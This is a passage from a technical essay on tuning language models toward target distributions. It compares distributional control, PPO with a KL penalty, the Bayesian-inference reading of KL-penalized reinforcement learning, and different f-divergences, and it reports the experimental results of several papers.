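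PPO with a KL penalty produced slightly more varied samples. The journalism sentence made up 4,418 of its 10,000 samples, and a second sentence made up 3,560. A similar loss of variety occurred in 5 of the 17 experiments. On average across all 17, PPO met the constraints slightly more often than distributional control did, but its training was less stable. Distributional control stayed closest to GPT-2, came closest to the target and had the best overall diversity scores.

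The comparison was not quite even, because the controller on PPO's penalty was set to keep the policy about 6 nats from GPT-2 whatever the constraint. Korbak and colleagues later ran six similar tasks with the same setting, and PPO ended between 5.88 and 6.03 nats away in all of them. For positive sentiment, the exact target was only about 2.1 nats from GPT-2, so the controller loosened the penalty until the policy had moved nearly three times as far as the task required. This probably explains part of the lost variety. For "WikiLeaks", the exact target was about 8.5 nats away, so the same setting was too strict for the word to appear every time, and PPO included it in 68% of its texts.

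Distributional control had the opposite weakness. In those six later tasks, the original method and the version with a baseline met the constraints only 49% to 77% of the time, although the target required 100%. REINFORCE scored 100% on all six. Khalifa and colleagues reply that a perfect score is trivial if diversity doesn't matter, because a model can repeat one acceptable sentence. That is true, but a model that violates its constraints in 23% to 51% of outputs would not be much use for blocking harmful text.

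To investigate the shortfall, they used ordinary supervised training to fine-tune GPT-2 on the 4,600 texts containing "amazing", with 500 held back for validation. These were true samples from the target, so they needed no weighting. At the point in training when the model best predicted the held-back texts, only 56% of its outputs contained the word. More training raised the percentage, but by then the model was memorizing its examples. The algorithm was therefore not the only cause of the shortfall. The network may have had difficulty representing a requirement that applies to a whole text, but lack of data could also explain the result, since the training set had only about 4,100 short texts.

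The objective also penalizes failures only mildly. If a model spread its successes exactly as the target does but succeeded only 60% of the time, the forward KL would be ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51 nats. An additional rejection step could remove the remaining failures when the model is used, and it would need far fewer samples than filtering the base model's output, because most samples would pass.

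### The experiments with shares

The biography experiments set targets for the share of biographies with a given trait, which the other three methods could not handle in the form tested. A simple rule counted pronouns to decide whether a biography was about a woman, and lists of words such as "astronomer" and "footballer" identified professions. The first experiment set one share, the second set four, and each of the other four combined a 50% share of women with a requirement that every biography be about someone in one chosen profession.

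| Experiment | Feature | Before | Goal | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four shares | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Sports only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 17.5% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Art only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.6% |
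| | Art | 11.4% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Business and politics only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 37.7% |
| | Business and politics | 10.1% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Science only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |

These are the figures that Khalifa and colleagues tabulate. Their running text differs slightly, giving 35.6% for women in the first experiment, for instance.

Every share moved in the right direction, several by a lot, but most missed their targets. The share of women never passed 38%. In the second experiment, science rose from 1.5% to only half its target. The method came close mainly where the share had to change little, as with business and politics.

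Part of the gap may come from the targets, because the search for λ stopped once the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and desired averages fell below 0.01. With a single feature, this allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, so the target in the first experiment could have had as few as 40% women. This tolerance can explain at most half of the 20 points by which science fell short.

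The rest of the gap must come from training, which reduces the forward KL. The forward KL again puts only a small penalty on an error that matters a great deal to someone who wants a balanced model. If a model matched the target in every way except for having 36.7% women instead of 50%, its forward KL from the target would be less than 0.04 nats.

Khalifa and colleagues presented as their main point that they treated the distribution over outputs as the goal, whereas reinforcement learning treats it as a means of earning high scores. They acknowledged a possible objection that a single good output may be enough for tasks like translation. Christiano later made a similar argument. *Sample What You Say* still cites Khalifa and colleagues' method in 2026 as a way to give a stated fraction of outputs some attribute, but the 2020 results are better evidence that one can specify such a fraction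 than that one can train a model to meet it.

### Extending the method to prompts

These experiments trained models to write freely, without a prompt. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended the method to tasks such as translation, where each prompt c needs its own target:

p_c(x) = a(x | c) · b(x, c) / Z_c

A single network then has to approximate all these targets on average. With one target, training can ignore Z because it only rescales the steps, but with many targets Z_c differs between prompts and has to be accounted for. On prompts where the base model rarely succeeds, the scores are small, and without correction these prompts would have almost no influence on training. The extended algorithm therefore samples several answers to each prompt, estimates Z_c from their average weight, and divides by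 this estimate.

One experiment fine-tuned a small English-to-French model, T5, to write number words as digits, so that "two" became "2" rather than "deux". The original model did this for 0.6% of sentences, and the tuned model for about 70%, with almost no loss in translation quality. Ignoring the differences in Z_c gave much worse results. REINFORCE also met the requirement, but it added all the digits to the end of each translation, and quality collapsed. Adding a KL penalty kept the model so close to the original that it hardly improved.

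## The view that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is Bayesian inference

The objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is written in terms of a reward r and a penalty weight β, but it also contains a target distribution, like the one a developer writes down explicitly in distributional control. Korbak and colleagues proved this in June 2022 with a few lines of algebra. In the same year, Korbak, Perez and Buckley drew the broader conclusion that tuning with a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian inference, and that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for tuning language models. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what one thinks the algebra explains.

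### The target inside the objective

The objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the base model:

J_β(π) = E_{x∼π}[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖a)

The divergence is also an average over samples from π, so the two terms combine:

J_β(π) = Σₓ π(x) · [ r(x) − β · log( π(x)/a(x) ) ]

Next, take −β outside the sum and write r(x)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β):

J_β(π) = −β · Σₓ π(x) · log( π(x) / (a(x) · exp(r(x)/β)) )

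The product a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) is an energy-based model. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives the tilted distribution, p(x) = a(x) · exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Replacing the product with Z · p(x) gives

J_β(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖p)

The term β · log Z does not depend on π, so raising the objective is the same as lowering KL(π‖p). If π can be any distribution, the only optimum is p. If the network can represent only some distributions, the same one is still best under both descriptions. The argument needs a positive β and a finite Z. Tan and Hong (2025) state in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that a policy falls short of the best possible objective by exactly β times its divergence from p, averaged over prompts.

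In the four-answer example, the targets for two values of β are as follows.

| Answer | Base a(x) | Reward r(x) | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.267 | near 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.435 | 0.512 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 0.218 | 0.256 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.080 | 0.232 |

For β = 1 the scores are 0.500, 0.815, 0.408 and 0.150. Their sum is Z ≈ 1.873, so the maximum objective is ln 1.873 ≈ 0.628. The base model has no penalty and reaches an objective of 0.505. It falls short of the maximum by 0.123, which equals its divergence from p. A policy that always answers D gets a reward of 1.1 but a divergence penalty of 3.00, so its objective is −1.90, far below the base model's.

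B remains twice as probable as C at every β, because their rewards are equal. The odds of D against B grow by a factor of exp(0.1/β), which is 1.11 for β = 1 and 2.72 for β = 0.1. (At very small β, nearly all the probability goes to D.)

### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood (the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula for p has the same form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley take the base model as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence and p as the posterior.

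To make this resemblance exact, they introduce a yes-or-no variable O, for "optimal", and set the probability of O = 1 given x to exp(r(x)), with β = 1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward may be positive. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward ensures this and leaves p unchanged. Subtracting 1.1 in the example gives probabilities of 0.33 for A, 0.90 for B and C, and 1 for D. If the base model generates answers and a judge accepts them at these rates, the accepted answers follow the tilted distribution exactly.

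The judge accepts a random answer from the base model with probability 0.62, whose logarithm is −0.47. For any policy π, the penalized objective with these shifted rewards is at most −0.47, and the gap is KL(π‖p). Statisticians call the probability of what was observed the "evidence", so the objective is an evidence lower bound. Variational inference is a standard technique that raises such a bound to bring a manageable distribution close to a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley value this derivation because it explains where the KL penalty comes from. Practitioners had added the penalty to keep text fluent, and on the Bayesian reading it brings in the prior.

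### Whether the evidence is evidence

The weak point of this reading is β. With the same rewards as before but β = 0.1, the imagined judge accepts B about 37% of the time and A about once in 60,000 times. The rewards don't determine which judge is right. In ordinary Bayesian inference, by contrast, the likelihood comes from a model of how observations arise, and that model determines how much each observation counts.

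Some rewards come with such a model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r(x)) is that probability, β must be 1, and p is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Setting β to 0.1 would raise the probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers had all found the text inoffensive, when the reward comes from only one classifier.

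Whether the result matches Bayesian conditioning also depends on the form of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used the log odds that a review is positive as the reward. With β = 1, a text that is 99% likely to be positive gets 11 times the weight of one that is 90% likely, whereas conditioning on positivity would give it 1.1 times the weight.

Statisticians have a broader notion of updating that might justify the word "evidence". *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) defends updating a prior through a loss function instead of a likelihood, and its rule agrees with Bayes' rule when the true likelihood is known. Exponentiated reward has this form, with −r as the loss. But *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) points out that a loss, unlike a likelihood, does not fix the scale of an update, so the analyst must choose the scale by an explicit rule, such as one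 based on how well predictions match held-out data. It describes the result as a model of how someone chooses under a stated loss. Korbak, Perez and Buckley give no such rule, and they concede that their view offers limited guidance on settings like β.

The posterior gives the rate at which the tuned model should produce each answer. B's probability of 0.435 means that the model should produce B 43.5% of the time, not that B has a 43.5% chance of being the best answer. The developer knows that D is the best answer because it has the highest reward.

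Rewards do combine in the way that separate pieces of evidence do in Bayesian inference. Tuning on one reward and then on another, with the first result as the new base model and the same β, leads to the same target as tuning once on the sum of the rewards. But a developer can also tune twice on the same reward. Two rounds with β = 1 lead to the same target as one round with β = 0.5, and A falls from 0.267 to 0.117 although the second round adds no new information. The reward is therefore literally evidence when it is a log-likelihood or a strict filter, and otherwise it expresses a preference whose strength the developer sets.

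### Stopping early as weaker evidence

Training often stops before the optimum, so the path matters as well as the destination. Tan and Hong work out the path for the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution instead of the weights. For a policy that can take any form and starts at the base model, the distribution after training time t is proportional to

a(x) · exp(c · r(x)), with c = (1 − exp(−βt))/β

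This is a tilted distribution at every moment, and c rises from 0 towards 1/β. A run with β = 1 that stops when c = 0.5 ends exactly at the target for β = 2. Without any penalty, c equals t, so stopping at time t gives the target for β = 1/t.

This gives some support to Korbak's reply to Jacob Hilton that early stopping acts as an implicit KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also observes that adding an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. It cites a finding that explicit penalties give a higher learned reward at a given divergence, but not a higher true reward. However, real training doesn't follow the path of tilted distributions. In the four-answer model, one ordinary gradient step raised the odds of B against C from 2 to 2.15, which no tilted distribution does.

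The natural gradient path also suggests why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖a) in experiments with human feedback, a pattern that Korbak, Perez and Buckley list as unexplained among the limitations of their view. Tilted distributions show the same pattern when the tilt is mild. If σ² is the variance of the reward under the base model, a mild tilt of strength c raises the average reward by about c · σ² and produces a divergence of about c² · σ²/2. Eliminating c gives a rise of about σ · √(2 · KL(π‖a)). For β = 1 in the four-answer example, this formula gives a rise of 0.241, and the actual rise is 0.236.

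### Modelling and inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley borrow the terms "modelling" and "inference" from probabilistic programming to describe the separation that distributional control relies on. Modelling is choosing a target distribution, and inference is approximating it or sampling from it. Variational inference trains a network to do this. Other methods, such as discarding unacceptable samples, change only how the network generates text. In principle, a developer could use a slow sampler to check whether a target captures what people want before training a model on it.

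Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, took the separation further. Users of a commercial model usually cannot adjust its weights, so they cannot train it by reinforcement learning. Hwang and colleagues instead tried to sample from its tilted distribution directly. They worked with agents, models that act in several steps, so x is a whole trajectory of actions and responses from the environment. The procedure has four steps:

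1. Collect trajectories from the unmodified model, and train a small network to predict future reward from the situation so far.
2. Run 15 new trajectories in parallel.
3. At chosen steps, weight each trajectory by its reward so far and its predicted future reward, then redraw all 15 according to these weights. Weak trajectories tend to disappear, and strong ones are duplicated.
4. Keep the finished trajectory with the highest reward.

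If the predictions are exact, steps 2 and 3 approach the tilted distribution as the number of trajectories grows. In a simulated web shop, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.49 with this method, compared with 0.40 for the best of 15 independent attempts. On a crafting task, however, GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the model's trajectories were already so good that redrawing removed some that would have succeeded. On a set of science tasks, a small Qwen model using the method with 25 trajectories scored higher than the same model trained with GRPO.

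The results show that a developer can pursue much the same objective without training the policy, but they test the Bayesian theory only loosely. The small network predicts plain future reward, whereas the theory uses the logarithm of the average exponentiated future reward. Also, because Step 4 maximizes, the main scores measure the best trajectory in each batch rather than a typical sample from the target.

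### Whether the equivalence favours either description

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue against reinforcement learning as a framework using two comparisons, which they call a double dissociation. Maximizing reward without a KL term leads to collapse, while minimizing divergence without reinforcement learning works well, as in distributional control or ordinary supervised training. They conclude that KL-penalized tuning succeeds because it minimizes divergence, and that "reward maximization" is another way to describe it that happens to be correct for one special reward.

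Both comparisons are overstated. The unpenalized objective forces collapse only when a single text has the highest reward, and several recipes from 2026 omit the penalty. Distributional control often failed to satisfy its filters.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley add that reinforcement learning avoids collapse only with rewards that make it equivalent to divergence minimization. A version of this holds even for the diversity objective built earlier from Christiano's suggestion, which scores two answers together and subtracts 1 if they match:

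2 · Σₓ π(x) · r(x) − Σₓ π(x)² = Σₓ r(x)² − Σₓ (π(x) − r(x))²

Maximizing the left side brings the list of probabilities as close as possible, in squared distance, to the list of rewards. But the objective came from asking for two good and different answers, not from trying to match a target. An objective can therefore be written as a distance even if the distance doesn't explain why anyone chose it.

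The equivalence also runs in the other direction. Tan and Hong solve the formula for the reward:

r(x) = β · log( p(x)/a(x) ) + β · log Z

Any target distribution that gives probability only to texts the base model can produce is therefore the optimum for some reward, which is minus infinity for texts the target excludes. Mathematically, neither description is more fundamental than the other.

The two views differ in practice when the developer replaces the base model. A developer who trusts the score keeps r and β and accepts whatever new target results. One who trusts a description of the whole output, such as the required share in the biography experiments, keeps that share and recalculates the reward. This difference is a better guide to which view fits a project than the formula the views share, though it leaves open what goals, if any, the trained model has. Korbak and colleagues make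 the related point that the target of KL-penalized training emerges from the reward and from a β that has no clear meaning.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

The two views do come apart in their gradients. The penalized reward of a text, r(x) − β · log(π(x)/a(x)), contains the policy's own probability, so it changes as the weights change. For any such reward R(x), the product rule gives

∇E_{x∼π}[R(x)] = E_{x∼π}[ ∇R(x) ] + E_{x∼π}[ R(x) · ∇log π(x) ]

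REINFORCE computes only the policy gradient, E_{x∼π}[R(x) · ∇log π(x)]. This is the full gradient when rewards are fixed, because ∇R(x) is zero. With the KL penalty, ∇R(x) is −β · ∇log π(x). Its average under π is −β · Σₓ ∇π(x), which is also zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. A program can therefore compute each sample's penalized reward, treat it as a fixed number and apply an ordinary policy gradient.

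The pseudo-reward P(x)/π(x) behaves differently. Its gradient is −(P(x)/π(x)) · ∇log π(x), so the reward-gradient term is exactly the negative of the policy gradient, and the two cancel. They have to, because, as noted earlier, the average pseudo-reward is Z for any policy:

E_{x∼π}[ P(x)/π(x) ] = Σₓ π(x) · P(x)/π(x) = Σₓ P(x) = Z

For the filtered target that excludes A, the average pseudo-reward is 0.5 under both the base model and the target. Under the base model, the pseudo-rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, C and D. Under the target, they are 0.5 for B, C and D. Distributional policy gradients make progress only because they leave out the reward-gradient term. Without it, they minimize the forward KL. Restoring it would stop the algorithm from learning.

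This also shows why Z is a good baseline. When π equals the target, every text it produces has a pseudo-reward of Z, so subtracting Z leaves zero and no sample changes the weights. Without the baseline, the update from each sample would still raise that sample's probability, and these updates would cancel only on average. When the samples come from a separate proposal q, the baseline becomes Z · π(x)/q(x).

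Korbak and colleagues compared the algorithm with and without this baseline on ten tasks. The baseline reduced gradient variance, brought the policy closer to the target and made training smoother, but it raised constraint satisfaction only slightly overall. The benefit was clearest with small batches. In the "amazing" test, training with the baseline needed a quarter as many samples with batches of 256 texts as with batches of 2,048.

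Programmers can also make the mistake of keeping only the term that vanishes. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes open-source projects and papers that estimate the KL divergence from samples and then differentiate the estimate as a loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) splits the gradient in the same way as the product rule above. Differentiating the estimate directly gives one term, and adding the estimate to the reward gives the other. For the simplest estimate, log(π(x)/a(x)) on samples from the current policy, the direct derivative averages to zero. The KL penalty then adds noise but, on average, no pull towards the base model, so training no longer targets the tilted distribution.

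### Exploration when the reward is known

An older objection concerns rewards that the learner does not yet know. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, consider a choice among many actions. One action gives a reward of 1. Another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the two are equally likely. The rest give slightly less than 1. Over many rounds, the learner should try the unknown action once, since compared with taking the action that gives 1, it loses at most 3 and may gain 1 in every later round. But the unknown action's expected reward is 0, so with 100 actions and β = 1, exponentiating expected rewards gives it a probability of about 0.4%. The learner will probably spend many rounds on actions whose rewards it already knows.

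*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a problem in which the learner must make the same choice L times in a row to reach an uncertain reward. A method based on exponentiated rewards in effect picks between two options with equal probability at each step, so it needs on the order of 2^L attempts. A learner that commits to one guess about the reward for the whole attempt needs two attempts on average.

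These criticisms apply to learners that estimate rewards as they go. Their targets change with their estimates, whereas Korbak and colleagues note that KL-penalized tuning of a language model has a target fixed in advance. O'Donoghue and colleagues distinguish controlling a known system from learning about an unknown one, and they grant that inference-based methods can do very well when exploration is not the bottleneck. If the reward comes from a test suite or a frozen reward model, a program can compute r for any text, so the tilted distribution leaves out no uncertainty about r.

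The equivalence theorem identifies the optimum but doesn't show how to reach it. Being able to score any text doesn't mean that the good texts have been found, and a policy gradient can't learn from successes it never samples, as in the example of the rare word "Wikileaks".

Agents raise a further difficulty because their environments can respond unpredictably. Tarbouriech and colleagues note that inference over exponentiated rewards matches entropy-regularized reinforcement learning when the environment is deterministic. If a search tool returns a useful page only by luck, reweighting whole trajectories by exponentiated reward makes the lucky result more probable, which no policy can do.

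The objection also regains force when r estimates something uncertain, such as what people prefer. Suppose D's reward of 1.1 is the average of two equally likely values, 0.1 and 2.1. O'Donoghue and colleagues favour a method called K-learning, which averages the exponentials of the possible rewards instead of exponentiating their average. With β = 1, this raises D's probability from 0.080 to 0.119. The increase is useful if people will rate the extra D answers and correct the reward. If the reward is frozen and the model is released straight to users, it favours the answer whose quality is least certain, and a cautious developer would want to lower that answer's probability instead.

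## Why the choice of divergence matters: reverse KL, forward KL and the measures between them

If the network can represent the target exactly, every divergence has the same minimum, the target itself. The choice of divergence matters when the network cannot represent the target or when training stops early, and at least one of these usually applies to language models. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reduces the reverse KL, while distributional policy gradients reduce the forward KL, so the two methods can produce different models from the same target.

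### An example with two symbols

Suppose a text consists of two symbols, each 0 or 1, and the target gives 00 and 11 probability one half each. A real language model could learn this easily, because it conditions the second symbol on the first. To imitate a network that is too limited for its target, suppose the model can only generate the two symbols independently, with probability s of a 0 in the first position and t in the second. Then 00 has probability st and 11 has probability (1 − s)(1 − t). The remaining probability goes to 01 and 10, which the target excludes.

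The forward KL is

KL(p‖π) = ½ · ln( ½ / (st) ) + ½ · ln( ½ / ((1 − s)(1 − t)) )

The forward KL is smallest when s and t are both one half, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. The model then gives each of the four strings a probability of one quarter, so half its probability goes to 01 and 10, which have zero probability under the target.

The reverse KL is infinite for any model that can produce 01 or 10, because the formula divides by the target probability of those strings, which is zero. Only two models avoid both strings, one that always produces 00 and one that always produces 11. The reverse KL of each is ln(1/½), which is again ln 2.

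Both divergences have the same nonzero minimum here, but the model that minimizes forward KL is wrong half the time, while the model that minimizes reverse KL never produces one of the two correct strings. Researchers call forward KL mass-covering because minimizing it tends to spread the model's probability over all of the target, even if some lands outside. They call reverse KL mode-seeking because minimizing it tends to concentrate the model on part of the target.

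The difference comes from how each divergence penalizes omissions. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a lower bound on the forward KL when a model neglects a group of texts. If the target gives the group half its probability and the model gives it 1%, the forward KL is at least 1.61, and the bound grows to infinity as the model's share approaches zero. If the model drops the group entirely but matches the target's proportions on everything else, the reverse KL is only ln 2, or about 0.69.

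A lopsided version of the example shows that covering the target does not preserve its proportions. In *Divergence measures and message passing*, Minka (2005) gives 00 a probability of one quarter and 11 a probability of three quarters. The best independent model under forward KL produces 0 a quarter of the time in each position, so it produces 11 nine times as often as 00, compared with three times as often in the target. Under reverse KL, the best model always produces 11. Always producing 00 is a worse local minimum, where a procedure that adjusts one symbol at a time would get stuck. Minka concludes that neither approximation is better in general, because the choice depends on which properties of the target one wants to keep.

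Minka also describes a continuous range of measures between the two, called α-divergences. In the example with equal weights, the optimum changes abruptly along this range. It is the uniform model from forward KL up to the halfway measure, the squared Hellinger distance, and a single string beyond that. Exactly halfway, every model with s = t is equally good. With Minka's unequal weights, the change is smoother, with the probability of picking 0 shrinking from one quarter and reaching zero at the halfway point.

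### The family of f-divergences

All these measures are f-divergences. To define one, choose a convex function f, meaning one whose slope never decreases, with f(1) = 0. Then average it over the target:

D_f(π‖p) = Σₓ p(x) · f( π(x)/p(x) )

A text contributes nothing if the model and the target give it the same probability. Choosing f(t) = t · ln t gives the reverse KL, and f(t) = −ln t gives the forward KL. If the target gives zero probability to a text that the model can produce, the ratio is infinite and the text contributes π(x) times f′(∞), where f′(∞) is the slope that f approaches as the ratio grows.

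Two other members of the family treat the model and the target symmetrically. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of them with their average, m = (π + p)/2, and adds KL(π‖m) to KL(p‖m). (Many texts halve this sum.)

Using a symmetric divergence does not remove the dilemma in the two-symbol example. Under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the uniform model and the two single-string models tie for best. Under total variation, two models tie for best. One sets s and t to about 0.71, which gives 00 its correct probability of one half, 11 only 9%, and the two wrong strings a combined 41%. The other swaps the probabilities of 00 and 11.

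Go and colleagues proved that one formula gives the gradient for the whole family:

∇D_f(π‖p) = E_{x∼π}[ f′( π(x)/p(x) ) · ∇log π(x) ]

The gradient of each term p(x) · f(π(x)/p(x)) with respect to the weights is f′(π(x)/p(x)) · ∇π(x), because the factors of p(x) cancel. Substituting ∇π(x) = π(x) · ∇log π(x), as in the policy gradient, turns the sum over texts into an average over the model's own samples. For texts that the target excludes, where p(x) = 0, the same formula holds with f′(∞) in place of f′(π(x)/p(x)).

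The result has the form of REINFORCE, with −f′(π(x)/p(x)) in place of the reward. The minus sign appears because training minimizes a divergence but maximizes a reward. A program can treat this pseudo-reward as a constant at each step, because the formula already gives the full gradient of the divergence.

An error in the estimate of the partition function Z does little harm under either KL divergence. It only rescales the steps under forward KL and adds a constant to the pseudo-reward under reverse KL. Under total variation and Jensen-Shannon, it changes the relative pseudo-rewards of different texts. In a test where Go and colleagues knew the true Z, their pooled estimates converged to it.

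### What the pseudo-rewards do

The pseudo-reward depends only on u = p(x)/π(x), the target probability of a text divided by its current probability under the model. The model produces a text too rarely when u is above 1 and too often when u is below 1. The last three columns give example pseudo-rewards, shifted by a constant so that the pseudo-reward is 0 at u = 1.

| Divergence | f(t) | Pseudo-reward | u = 100 | u = 1/100 | u = 0 |
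|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −ln t | u | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | t · ln t | ln u − 1 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(1 − t) | ½ if u > 1, −½ if u < 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | t · ln(2t/(t + 1)) + ln(2/(t + 1)) | ln(1 + u) − ln 2 | 3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

With forward KL, the pseudo-reward rises linearly with u. When the model samples a text it produces far too rarely, the update raises that text's probability sharply. But the pseudo-reward for overproduced texts never falls below −1, so a text that is a million times too common gets almost the same pseudo-reward as one that is a hundred times too common.

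Reverse KL has no such floor. A text the model produces a million times too often gets a pseudo-reward of −13.8, so training strongly pushes the model away from texts to which the target gives low probability. Texts the model produces too rarely get a much smaller reward than under forward KL, and they rarely receive it because the model rarely samples them.

The Jensen-Shannon pseudo-reward follows the milder of the two KL divergences in each direction. It grows only logarithmically for neglected texts, as reverse KL's does, and has a floor for overproduced texts, as forward KL's does. The total variation pseudo-reward depends only on whether a text's probability is below or above its target. It is ½ for a text at 1% of its target probability and still ½ at 99%, then jumps to −½ once the model passes the target. Updates therefore stay just as large when the model is nearly right.

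That bluntness is a problem in the four-answer example. The target excludes A and gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the model gives the four answers 0.10, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05. Total variation gives both A and B −0.5, although A is wrong and B is a correct answer that the model produces slightly too often. Jensen-Shannon gives A −0.69 and B only −0.07.

The smooth measures behave alike when the model is close to the target. If u is 1.01, the pseudo-reward is 0.0100 under forward KL, 0.00995 under reverse KL, and about half as much under Jensen-Shannon. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that the gradients of forward and reverse KL agree to first order near the target. Total variation is an exception because of its jump.

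### Earlier methods as special cases

Older training methods correspond to particular choices of target and divergence. For example, the distributional policy gradient of Parshakova and colleagues corresponds to forward KL, for which the pseudo-reward is p(x)/π(x), or P(x)/π(x) divided by the constant Z.

With reverse KL and the tilted distribution as the target, the pseudo-reward is

r(x)/β − log( π(x)/a(x) ) − log Z − 1

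The last two terms are constants, so they do not affect the average gradient. Multiplying the rest by β gives r(x) − β · log(π(x)/a(x)), the penalized reward from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A developer can therefore keep that method's target and change its divergence. Before this work, researchers usually paired filters with forward KL and rewards with reverse KL, so a comparison of two methods often changed both the target and the divergence.

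Plain REINFORCE appears as a limiting case. Kruszewski and colleagues, who apply α-divergences to theorem proving, number them in the opposite direction from Minka, so that α = 0 is forward KL and α = 1 is reverse KL. Their pseudo-reward is

( u^(1−α) − 1 ) / (1 − α)

With the filtered target and α = 0.999, the pseudo-reward is u raised to the power 0.001, apart from the constants. It is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.995 for a correct answer that is a hundred times too common, and 1.005 for one that is a hundred times too rare. In practice, every correct answer gets a reward of about 1. The divergence still has its minimum at the filtered target, but its gradient contains almost no information about the relative proportions of correct answers.

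At the forward KL end of the range, Kruszewski and colleagues recover rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on base-model samples that pass the filter.

### Why hard constraints rule out reverse KL

A hard constraint gives some texts a target probability of exactly zero. The standard output layer of a language model never does, so the model always has some chance of breaking the constraint, and the reverse KL is infinite for every setting of the weights. Because the reverse KL stays infinite even when the failure rate falls from 1% to one in a billion, it cannot guide training. The other three divergences stay finite because their slopes f′(∞) are finite: 0 for forward KL, ½ for total variation and ln 2 for Jensen-Shannon.

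For this reason Go and colleagues could not use reverse KL with filtered targets. To include it, they also ran the same tasks with a softer target, the tilted distribution for a reward of 1 when the text meets the constraint and 0 when it does not. Texts that fail keep some probability under this target, depending on β and on how rare success was originally. With β = 0.1, the target multiplies the weight of each successful text by exp(10), about 22,000. A required word that originally appeared in one text in a thousand would then appear in 96% of texts, but one that appeared in 8 texts in a million would appear in only 15%. With the rarer word, even a model that matched the target perfectly would usually fail the constraint.

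Kruszewski and colleagues prove that lowering β brings the tilted distribution arbitrarily close to the filter. But the method then penalizes each failure by 1/β more than a success, and the reward increasingly dominates the gradient. At β = 0 the method becomes plain REINFORCE.

### The 2023 experiments

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks. Most of the tasks used the same small GPT-2 and short texts as the 2020 experiments, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it holds the target fixed while changing the divergence. Go and colleagues also measured each model with every divergence that was finite for the task, regardless of which one it was trained on.

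In the sentiment task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text was positive, and β was 0.1. Training on reverse KL gave by far the lowest reverse KL and the most positive texts, but it did not lower the other three divergences. The texts it produced also overlapped more with one another, with a Self-BLEU-5 score of 0.70 compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for the others. Individual texts were more fluent according to a separate language model, which fits the idea that the trained model had learned a high-quality part of the target and neglected the rest. Training on any of the other three lowered all four divergences, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall.

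The single-word tasks each required "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" or "Wikileaks", words that the base model used at rates from 1 in 1,000 texts to 8 in a million. The average success rate was 45% with forward KL, 60% with total variation, 60% with reverse KL and 66% with Jensen-Shannon. The uncertainties on these averages, 9 to 20 percentage points, are too large to rank the top three with confidence. Reverse KL again gave lower entropy, but on these tasks the texts did not differ significantly in diversity, so its narrowing effect varied with the task.

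Two tasks set requirements for the whole distribution. In the first, the GPT-2 model tuned on biographies had to produce texts that were all about science and half about women. Every other divergence beat forward KL, which Khalifa and colleagues had used, and reverse KL came closest to the target, with some loss of entropy. In the second, a classifier rated how favourably texts described people, and the aim was to raise the average for texts about Muslims to the average for texts about Christians. These averages started at 0.385 and 0.568, and training closed a little over a third of the gap on average across the methods. Total variation did worst on this task because the model started close to its target, where the jump in the pseudo-reward makes the updates noisy.

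The summarization experiment used a small T5 model and news articles. A summary passed if it named at least four people, places or other entities and all of them appeared in the article. Training with Jensen-Shannon again brought the model closer to the target than training with forward KL. The summaries also became more similar to human-written ones, although the training never used those.

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to see whether the choice of divergence would stop mattering in larger models. Larger models produced more positive texts, but the ranking of the divergences stayed broadly the same. This range of model sizes is too narrow to settle how much the choice matters for today's models.

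### Why forward KL often lost on its own measure

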